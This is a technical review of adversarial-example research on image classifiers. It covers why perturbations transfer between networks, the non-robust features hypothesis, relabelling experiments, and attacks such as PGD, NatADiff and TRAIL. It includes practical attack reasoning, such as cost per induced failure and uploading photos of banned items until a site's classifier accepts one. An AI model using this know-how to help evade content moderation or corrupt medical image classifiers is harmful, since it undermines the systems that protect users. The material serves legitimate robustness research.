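Perturbations are quick to compute. On one high-end graphics card, Collins and colleagues needed an average of 0.3 seconds per image for PGD, 0.7 for AutoAttack and 103.1 for NatADiff.

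A low transfer rate matters less if the attacker can submit many images. PGD raises the failure rate by 1.6 points, or one extra failure for every 63 images, which takes about 19 seconds of computing. NatADiff raises it by about 33 points, or one extra failure for every three images, which takes roughly five minutes. PGD would therefore need less computing per extra failure despite its poor transfer, while NatADiff would suit an attacker with only a few attempts. These figures are rough, and an attack designed to transfer would probably do better than both.

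Natural hard photographs take more work to collect than gradient-crafted perturbations take to make, at least for a test set. Hendrycks and colleagues may have needed as many as 1.6 million predictions, counting both networks and all ten crops, to find the 80 dragonfly pictures in ImageNet-A. The human work was probably a bigger burden than the computation. Graduate students spent several months building ImageNet-A and a companion dataset, and memorised the classes so they could exclude photographs showing more than one.

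An attacker, however, doesn't need a clean and varied test set, and may need only one picture. About one dragonfly photograph in nine passed the ResNet-50 filter, although some of these will have been unclear or mislabelled. Searching for such photographs also requires only a model's predictions, whereas PGD requires its gradients. An attacker who can submit pictures to the target model and see its predictions can search for its errors directly, without relying on transfer.

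#### Can the attacker choose the picture?

An attacker who can submit any picture does not need to perturb one. Someone trying to sell a banned item online could photograph it from several angles and upload whichever picture the site's classifier accepts. Collins and colleagues call natural failures the strongest of these unrestricted attacks, because they are valid inputs with nothing added. A defence that works by removing perturbations would therefore not stop them.

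This argument fails if the attacker can't choose the picture. An attacker who wants a classifier to misread one particular medical scan has to alter that scan, and a different scan that fools every model is no help. With access to the model's gradients, PGD altered 99.4% of photographs successfully. Searching is also less useful if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. The filtering for ImageNet-A showed that some confusions are far more common than others, so a rare one could take much longer to find.

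An attacker who has to use a given photograph can also change it more than PGD allows. *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) redraws the photograph with a diffusion model. It first adjusts the diffusion model on that photograph so that the output fools the source classifier but stays close to the original. It then adds some noise to the photograph and uses the adjusted model to remove it, guided by the classifier's gradient.

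In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 as the source, the redrawn pictures fooled seven other classifiers 75.1% of the time on average, compared with an error rate of 10.4% on the originals. They fooled ViT-B/32 48.4% of the time and a CLIP model 70.4% of the time, compared with error rates of 11.1% and 30.6% on the originals. When the researchers asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each image belonged to its correct class, its error rate rose only from 6.9% on the originals to 25.1% on the redrawn pictures.

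Some of these errors may come from the redrawing itself. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, ACA, another method that redraws photographs, fooled the other eight models about 50% of the time whether the source was ResNet-50, Inception v3 or ViT-H. This suggests that much of its effect did not depend on the source model. The source clearly mattered for TRAIL. In tests by Xue and colleagues, 86.7% of its pictures fooled ResNet-152 when the source was ResNet-50, compared with 63.3% when it was ViT-B/32.

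## How could features of the training data make perturbations transfer?

A perturbation computed on one network can fool another that has a different design and was trained on different pictures, so the two networks must share a weakness. Ilyas and colleagues trace such weaknesses to patterns that really do help with classification, whereas many researchers had treated the weaknesses as flaws caused by the large number of pixels in a picture or by chance patterns in the training set. According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks learn non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile, because these features improve accuracy. A perturbation that reverses features two networks share will then mislead both.

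### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. It could measure how furry an animal is or how bright one pixel is. For simplicity, they consider two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across all pictures.

A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive $\rho$, if

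$$E\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho.$$

Here $E$ is the average over pictures $x$ and their labels. The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means the feature predicts the label well.

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has done their worst:

$$E\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

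The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the changes the attacker may make, such as all those within a limit $\epsilon$, and "inf" means the lowest value these changes can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ well above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$, so on average the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

The same feature can therefore be robust under a small perturbation limit and non-robust under a larger one. The definition doesn't require non-robust features to be invisible to people, although Ilyas and colleagues argue that people can't comprehend them.

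To show why training uses fragile features, they consider a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and predicts the class that matches the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

$$-E\Big[\,y \cdot \Big(b + \sum_f w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)\Big].$$

Increasing a feature's weight lowers this loss in proportion to $E[y \cdot f(x)]$, the feature's usefulness. The loss doesn't depend on how the feature responds to perturbations, so a fragile feature lowers it as much as an equally useful robust one. Real networks use more complicated losses, such as cross-entropy, but ordinary training still computes them only on unperturbed pictures. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture, so relying on a fragile feature raises the loss.

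### An example with 10,000 pixels

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset in which many weak clues add up to a strong but fragile one. Suppose each picture has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and 10,000 pixels whose values vary independently around a mean of $0.05y$ with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the label from the sign of a single pixel would be right only 52% of the time.

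The average of all the pixels also has a mean of $0.05y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. The mean is therefore five standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the wrong label about once in 3.5 million pictures. After rescaling, the usefulness $E[y \cdot f(x)]$ is about 0.05 for one pixel and 0.98 for the average.

An attacker now shifts every pixel by 0.1 against the label, down if $y = +1$ and up if $y = -1$. The shift is only a tenth of a pixel's normal variation, but it moves the mean of the average from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$. The classifier is now wrong almost every time, and the usefulness of the average falls from 0.98 to $-0.98$. If the attacker shifted each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the average would typically move by only 0.001. Random noise is similarly weak against real networks,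 as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

The dataset also contains one robust feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and is otherwise its opposite. Its value is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.1 can't reverse it. A classifier that used only this feature would resist the attack but misclassify 5% of unperturbed pictures, so ordinary training favours the average. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this dataset is right at most 19% of the time under such an attack.

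That trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from how the dataset was built. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier, because nothing in the loss favours the robust one.

#### Why the same shift fools a second model

Tsipras and colleagues point out that any classifier trained on this kind of data will rely on the weak pixels, so the same perturbation will transfer between classifiers trained on separate samples. This holds even if each classifier learns the weights imperfectly.

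Suppose two models are each trained on 1,000 labelled pictures, with none in common. In each model, a pixel's weight is the average, over that model's sample, of the pixel's value times the label. The ideal weight is 0.05 and the sampling error is about 0.03, so about 94% of the weights have the right sign. The attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1 using the first model's gradient, which has the same signs as its weights. About 94% of the pixels move against the label and the rest move with it. The second model then misclassifies more than 99.9% of the altered pictures.

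The models share no training pictures, but their pictures follow the same statistical pattern, and each model has learned a noisy version of it. This could explain why perturbations transferred between Szegedy and colleagues' networks even when the networks had learned from different halves of the data. It could also explain why the smallest perturbations transfer poorly, since a shift that only just reverses the first model's total may leave the second model's total on the correct side.

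But the transfer in this example follows from how the dataset was built, so experiments are needed to test whether real photographs contain useful patterns this fragile.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on pictures in which, as far as possible, only the perturbations predicted the label. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet that combines 203 of its classes into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

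They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50. For each training picture, they chose a target class, ran PGD for 100 steps to make the network predict that class, and changed the picture's label to match. The changes had a root-mean-square size of at most about two brightness levels, so a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" still looked like a dog but had the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

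They chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, every class was equally likely for every picture. In the fixed version, each picture got the label of the class after its own in the list, and pictures in the last class got the label of the first.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
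| Perturbed towards random classes and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks were trained on almost no pictures whose labels a person would accept, yet they classified normal pictures far better than chance. They must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in normal pictures. If the perturbations had only exploited accidental flaws in the first network, training on them would not have helped the new networks classify normal pictures.

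The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the restricted ImageNet ones because their baseline is clearer. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. In restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test set has the same mix. Neither relabelled set encourages that answer, though. The random version makes all nine labels equally common, and the fixed version gives every dog the label of another group.

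The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures collected to resemble CIFAR-10, where the networks scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version on five sets of medical images. The new networks did better than chance on all five. Their accuracy, averaged over classes, was 59.24% on tissue samples (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks shared one convolutional design.

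Mouton and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a network loses by avoiding fragile features. On the tissue samples, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. Adversarial training may lower accuracy for other reasons too, but the 12-point gap is consistent with ordinary networks gaining a lot of accuracy from features that small perturbations can reverse.

#### Why the fixed version is the stricter test

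In the random version, a picture's visible content starts out unrelated to its new label, but the perturbation can create a faint link between them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a single robust feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that a perturbation can change by at most 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature useless, since half the cats and half the dogs are labelled "cat". Perturbing each picture towards its new label then raises the feature by 0.1 in the pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in those labelled "dog". A network could learn from this small difference and use it to recognise real cats, even though the feature is robust.

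In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that this happens in practice. Robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version.

The fixed version rules out this explanation. In the two-class example, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog gets the label "cat", so the robust feature points to the wrong label in every picture. The perturbation can weaken this link by a tenth but can't reverse it. A network that learned the visible feature would label real cats as dogs and score below chance on the normal test. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from patterns that the perturbations reversed. The network learned these patterns even though the visible content also predicted the training labels perfectly.

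Ilyas and colleagues also checked how much the network relied on visible content. The training labels would have taught it to match that content with the next class, and it assigned 16.2% of normal test pictures this way. It classified 43.7% correctly and put the remaining 40% or so in other wrong classes. So the network used both kinds of feature, but the fragile ones had more influence.

As a control, the researchers computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change when an image is slightly altered, and repeated the fixed relabelling. The new network classified only 5.8% of normal pictures correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. Without effective perturbations, it mostly learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. With random relabelling, the control's accuracy was 25.2%, which is above chance and may reflect the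 weak link between robust features and labels that Goh measured.

#### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on pictures without those features should produce a more resistant network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took a second picture at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it internally in almost the same way as the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. The new pictures therefore contained the features that the adversarially trained network used, while any other features came from the random picture and had no link to the label.

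The last column below gives accuracy under an attack whose limit was half as large as in the relabelling experiment.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the resistant network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% |
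| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% |

The third network never saw a perturbed picture during training but classified nearly half of the attacked pictures correctly. The fourth went through the same procedure with an ordinary network's features and had almost no resistance, so rebuilding the pictures doesn't create resistance by itself. The training data therefore affects how vulnerable a network becomes. The rebuilt pictures still gave much less protection than adversarial training. At the full limit, the third network's accuracy fell to 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for the second. The method may leave some fragile features in place, or the data may be only part of the cause.

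### Do networks that learn these features share more failures?

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain features another network can learn, but it doesn't show that these features make the perturbations transfer. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed version of the relabelled pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured each one's accuracy on normal pictures. They also trained each architecture in the ordinary way and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled it.

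Architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often. The hypothesis predicts this, because an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's fragile features from relabelled pictures should also learn them from normal ones. The same pattern appeared for targeted transfer.

However, this correlation covers only five architectures, and the experiment did not vary the features alone. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways could both learn more from ResNet-50's perturbations and be fooled by them more often. A stronger test would train several copies of one architecture to rely on ResNet-50's fragile features to different degrees, then compare how often ResNet-50's perturbations fooled each copy.

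Engstrom and colleagues point to another result that fits the trend. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that did not transfer, and a new network could not learn to classify normal pictures from them.

The same result shows that an image can fool a network without containing any useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They state that their findings do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability, and their later reply adds that they never meant to claim that the dataset is solely responsible or that perturbations cannot exploit flaws in the model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise notes that the theory does not cover perturbations that do not directly use non-robust features. The hypothesis is therefore that shared features cause some of the transfer, but the experiments do not measure how much.

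### How can shared features lead to different mistakes?

Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that on ImageNet a perturbation often fails to push two networks towards the same wrong class, although one might expect it to if the networks use the same features.

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) argues that the hypothesis is consistent with networks misclassifying the same perturbed picture in different ways, because a perturbation may add fragile features of several classes at once. If a perturbed picture of a cat contains some features of dogs and some of frogs, a network that gives more weight to the dog features will classify it as a dog, and one that gives more weight to the frog features will classify it as a frog.

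A perturbation may fail to transfer between two models that use exactly the same features if the models weight those features differently. In the supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda and colleagues compare two classifiers that use the same 10,000 weak pixels. The first classifier's weights rise from 1 to 10,000 across the pixels, and the second's fall from 10,000 to 1. Both are right more than 99.99% of the time on unperturbed pictures. An attacker then shifts only the first 5,000 pixels by 0.1 against the label. The first classifier is still right about 98.5% of the time because it gives these pixels little weight, but the second is right only about 1.5% of the time.

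#### How often do the mistakes match?

Waseda and colleagues measured this in real networks using three ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and STL-10 (somewhat larger colour pictures). They kept only pictures that the source and target networks both classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source network. The target network could then classify the perturbed version correctly, make the same mistake as the source network, or make a different one.

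In most of the transferred errors, the target network made the same mistake as the network the perturbations were crafted on. Across target networks, the share of images that fooled the target and the share that caused the same mistake correlated at above 0.99. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that perturbations contain features of a specific class. But some of the correlation is automatic, because the images that caused the same mistake are most of the images that fooled the target.

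Two networks also made different mistakes even when they had the same architecture and starting values and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures. On STL-10, one-step targeted perturbations caused this about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations led both networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not make different mistakes less common.

With only ten classes, two networks are fairly likely to make the same mistake by chance, so Waseda and colleagues also tested 100 classes of aircraft photographs, using ResNet-18 as the source and VGG-16 as the target. When targeted attacks fooled both networks, the two made the same mistake 6.0% to 9.8% of the time, depending on the attack. This is well above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but in more than 90% of the shared failures the networks gave different wrong answers. Untargeted attacks produced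 the same mistake much more often, perhaps because both networks already confused the same similar aircraft.

#### Features of two classes in one picture

Waseda and colleagues then tested whether one perturbed picture can contain features of two wrong classes. They chose two random classes for each CIFAR-10 training picture and computed a single perturbation that pushed a ResNet-18 towards the first and a VGG-16 towards the second. The perturbations succeeded on both networks for 95.4% of the pictures. They labelled the set once with the first classes and once with the second, trained new networks on each version, and tested them on normal pictures.

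| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that the first ResNet-18 predicted | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Classes that the first VGG-16 predicted | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Three of the four networks did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the same pictures contained useful features of two classes besides the one people see. The fourth, the ResNet-18 in the second row, learned practically nothing. Unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation as an inability to use VGG-16's features, because in a similar experiment with two VGG-16s, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with one set of labels and 11.0% with the other.

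Because the target classes were random, robust features may also have contributed to these scores, as Goh found in the original experiment. A version with fixed class shifts would be more convincing.

If networks make different mistakes because they use features differently, a perturbation made from features that several networks share should cause fewer such mistakes. Waseda and colleagues tested this with targeted perturbations of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They computed one set on a ResNet-18 alone and another on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, then tested both sets on a VGG-16.

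| Source networks | Images that fooled ResNet-18 | Of these, also fooled VGG-16 | Same mistake on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 676 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,058 | 842 |

Adding the second source raised the transfer rate from 15% to 35% among images that fooled ResNet-18. The share of transferred errors in which both networks gave the same wrong answer rose from 63% to 80%. The perturbations fooled ResNet-18 less often, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to the loss of features that only ResNet-18 used. But a perturbation of the same size that has to fool two networks would probably fool each less often whatever the cause. The result for VGG-16 is better evidence for shared features, because VGG-16 was not used to compute the perturbations and still predicted the same wrong class nearly twice as often.

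## Can perturbations transfer for reasons other than features of the data?

Two networks that learn the same fragile patterns should be fooled by the same perturbations. But networks could also share weaknesses because they have similar architectures, training objectives or ways of fitting a lot of information into limited space. Some perturbations exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

### Perturbations built not to transfer

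An ordinary targeted attack lowers the source network's loss for the chosen class $t$. Nakkiran added a second aim, which was that ten other networks should still recognise the true class $y$. The attack lowers the sum

$$J_f(x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{f_i}(x, y),$$

where $J_f$ is the loss of the source network and $J_{f_i}$ the loss of the $i$-th other network. All of them were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting values. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed pictures on a new ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, and repeated the fixed relabelling experiment, in which each picture gets the label of the next class.

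| Attack with a limit of 8/255 | Source predicts the chosen class | New network predicts the chosen class | Accuracy on normal pictures after relabelled training | Normal pictures assigned to the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A perturbation within the same size limit as PGD's can therefore fool the network it was crafted on almost every time, yet contain almost nothing that another network responds to or can learn from. Nakkiran concludes that PGD finds features of the data, but that "bugs", quirks of one network, are also abundant.

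*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result across architectures and on ImageNet. An ordinary attack on ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16 50.3% of the time. When the attack was changed to avoid fooling VGG-16, that rate fell to 0.6%, but the images still fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. This is less surprising than Nakkiran's result because the attack used VGG-16's own gradients. When the attack used separately trained copies of the models instead, the lowest transfer rate was 5.26%.

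These results show that the feature hypothesis doesn't explain all vulnerability, but it could still explain transfer, because perturbations that exploit bugs of this kind don't transfer. Engstrom and colleagues even count Nakkiran's result as support for their view.

That support is limited because the second term in Nakkiran's sum removes anything that fools the ten other networks, whatever its origin. If the ResNet-18s also shared a weakness that came from their architecture, the attack would have avoided that too. The experiment shows that transfer and learnable patterns disappear together, but not that one causes the other.

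The PGD row also complicates the original relabelling result. Ilyas and colleagues found that their new network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content, and Engstrom and colleagues use this to argue that the perturbations contain more than a faint trace of useful features. In Nakkiran's version, the visible content had more influence than the perturbations, although accuracy was still well above chance. The strength of the effect evidently depends on the attack and the network.

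#### How much do robust features leak?

Goh tested whether robust features could explain the relabelling results instead. He took ten features from an adversarially trained linear classifier, for which robustness can be checked mathematically, and trained a new linear classifier on these features alone. With fixed relabelling, it scored 6.8% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, which is below chance. Goh therefore found no sign that robust features had helped.

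Goh may understate how much robust features contribute under random relabelling. He compares his figure of 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the score on restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' network scored 63.3%, so robust features could account for more than a third of its accuracy, and a more complex classifier might extract more from them. Mouton and colleagues' results on medical images come only from random relabelling, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

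#### Vulnerable networks without fragile data

Nakkiran also built a dataset that seems to have no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel made this network misclassify almost every test picture.

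The network was robust after its first pass through the training pictures, but became fragile later, when it had to bend its decision boundary around the mislabelled ones. Nakkiran does not report whether these perturbations fooled a second network, so the example does more to explain why a network is vulnerable than why perturbations transfer between networks.

Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can define another function that gives the same value on every real picture but a different value on slightly altered ones. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset with a robust feature also has a non-robust one. The definition alone therefore can't show that one dataset makes networks more vulnerable than another. Transfer depends on which of these functions networks learn.

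#### Larger perturbations affect more networks

Nakkiran had to search for bugs deliberately, but ordinary attacks also find them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the researchers attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained four more from different starting values. They measured how much the perturbation changed the average prediction of these four, then divided that by the typical difference in prediction between ordinary pictures of the original class and the new one. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly changed the average prediction, and a score of 1 means that the change was as large as the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes.

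When the limit was small, a sizable share of the successful perturbations scored close to 0. Above a certain limit, most successful perturbations changed the other networks' predictions too. This fits the poor transfer of DeepFool and other attacks that look for the smallest possible change.

PGD perturbations also survive changes to the picture much better than those made with Nakkiran's method. The researchers randomly cropped, flipped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures that they had perturbed with a limit of 16/255. The source network still predicted the chosen class for 95.1% of the PGD pictures. For pictures perturbed with Nakkiran's method, it still predicted the chosen class for only 3.9% and went back to the correct class for 85.7%. This may be why attacks transfer better when they resize and pad the picture at each step.

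However, the score isn't independent evidence that features of the data cause transfer, because it identifies such features by their effect on other networks. All five networks were also ResNet-50s, so the score would count a weakness common to that architecture as a feature of the data.

### How close are the decision boundaries?

A perturbation transfers if it moves the image across both networks' decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many directions lead across a boundary and how far apart two models' boundaries are.

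They counted orthogonal directions, meaning directions at right angles to one another. If the loss changes in proportion to the size of the perturbation, the largest possible number is

$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the loss increase needed to fool the network divided by the largest increase the attacker can achieve within the limit. The brackets mean rounding down. If following the gradient raises the loss three times as much as necessary, then $\alpha$ is one third and there are nine orthogonal directions that each raise it enough. Doubling the limit quadruples the number of directions, which gives two networks more chances to share some.

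On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for a simple network without convolutions, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of only 15 directions, of which two transferred. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of up to about 46 brightness levels, nearly twice that of the enlarged perturbations Szegedy and colleagues used.

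Tramèr and colleagues then moved digits in three kinds of direction: towards a perturbed version, a real digit of another class, and a random picture. In all three, most pairs of models had decision boundaries that were closer to each other than to the original digit. In the perturbed direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the digit and 0.32 from the other network's boundary. A perturbation about 20% larger than the minimum needed to fool the source network should therefore often fool both.

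This prediction is more exact than the feature hypothesis's, but it doesn't seem to hold for ImageNet. Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations always fooled the source network but rarely the others, and reliable transfer required changes more than ten times as large. The boundaries of ImageNet networks may be further apart, relative to their distance from the photographs, than those of digit classifiers.

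#### A perturbation without a source model

Tramèr and colleagues found that the data partly explain why the boundaries are close. They shifted each image of a 3 or a 7 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, away from its own class. This requires no gradients or source model. The shift sometimes left a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still recognize the original.

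| Model | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Network without convolutions | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing between two classes would be right half the time, so the shift left three of the four models close to chance. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, any accurate quadratic classifier for this task must be vulnerable to the same shift as a linear one. The convolutional network didn't meet those conditions and lost less accuracy. The geometric explanation and the feature hypothesis are compatible here, because a simple property of the data places the boundaries of different models in similar positions.

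#### Two accurate models with separate weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset on which two accurate models are both vulnerable, but not to the same perturbations. They began with a linear and a quadratic model that both distinguished 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy. Perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time.

The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every picture. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel identifies the digit by itself, so a linear model can't use them. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit.

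After training on these pictures, both models were still vulnerable, but to different changes. An ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear model, while changing the sign of the two central pixels so that their product was wrong fooled only the quadratic one. Fooling both required combining the two perturbations.

The feature hypothesis predicts this result, because the models learned different fragile features. But both models learned from the same dataset, so a fragile feature in the data is not enough for transfer. Both models must also be able to learn the feature and must use it. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and note that some fragile features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

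### Does the training objective decide which features networks share?

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from labelled pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added diffusion models and networks trained in two other ways that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

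Li and colleagues rebuilt training pictures as Ilyas and colleagues had, from the features of either an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one. They trained networks on these pictures with each method, then trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal representations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as a fraction of the same method's accuracy with normal pictures.

| Dataset and training method | Pictures with robust features | Pictures with non-robust features |
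|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, labelled | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Robust features remained useful under every training method, but non-robust ones lost much of their value when training didn't use labels. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels also worked poorly under the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, and compare them to a backdoor pattern, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network associates it with a class.

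The comparison with a backdoor goes too far. The patterns in the relabelling experiment helped new networks classify normal pictures, which a backdoor mark couldn't do because it doesn't occur in them. A less drastic explanation is that training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern just because it predicts the class. The network may instead learn the visible content, which in the rebuilt pictures is mostly unrelated to the label.

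Perturbations showed the same division. They transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained contrastively. In another test, an attack that raised the loss for one kind of training had little effect on the loss for the other. A hypothesis based only on the data doesn't predict this, because the underlying pictures were the same.

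An explanation of transfer has to include the training objective as well as the data. The link between a faint pattern and a label exists in the data whether or not any network learns it, but the data may contain many more such patterns than a network uses, and the objective influences which ones it learns.

Li and colleagues also question whether removing fragile features from the pictures produces resistant networks. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from robust features, and its accuracy was 12.4% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. With a limit of 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% accuracy for a similar network and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

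The two groups explain the shortfall differently. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data. The other group found that the rebuilt pictures still contain fragile features, so more of the vulnerability could come from the data than the experiment indicates.

### Are fragile features parts of robust ones?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many fragile features are small parts of larger patterns that people would recognise. For example, a network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose. The texture predicts "dog" because it appears with the rest of the dog, but a small perturbation can erase or imitate it. Fragile features that have nothing to do with what people see could instead be accidents of how someone collected or processed the pictures.

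To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled pictures in which, as far as possible, only fragile features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on pictures rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks, so that only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

With fixed relabelling, which rules out help from leaked robust features, the classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, depending on how resistant the rebuilding network was. Guessing would score 10%, so the effect was small. It was larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4% and guessing would score about 11%.

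Springer and colleagues interpret any score above chance as proof that the two kinds of feature overlap. That follows only if the rebuilt pictures have no separate fragile features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that such pictures do have them. The classifiers may have scored above chance just by recognising those fragile features.

Springer and colleagues expected robust features to vary less between networks than fragile ones, because a network could learn many different small parts of a dog but has fewer ways to represent the whole animal. To test this, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures from the features of other ResNet-50s and had an ordinary ResNet-50 classify them. It classified 58.3% correctly when the pictures came from another ordinary network, 79.9% when they came from one that was very slightly resistant to perturbations, and 56.3% when they came from one that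 was much more resistant.

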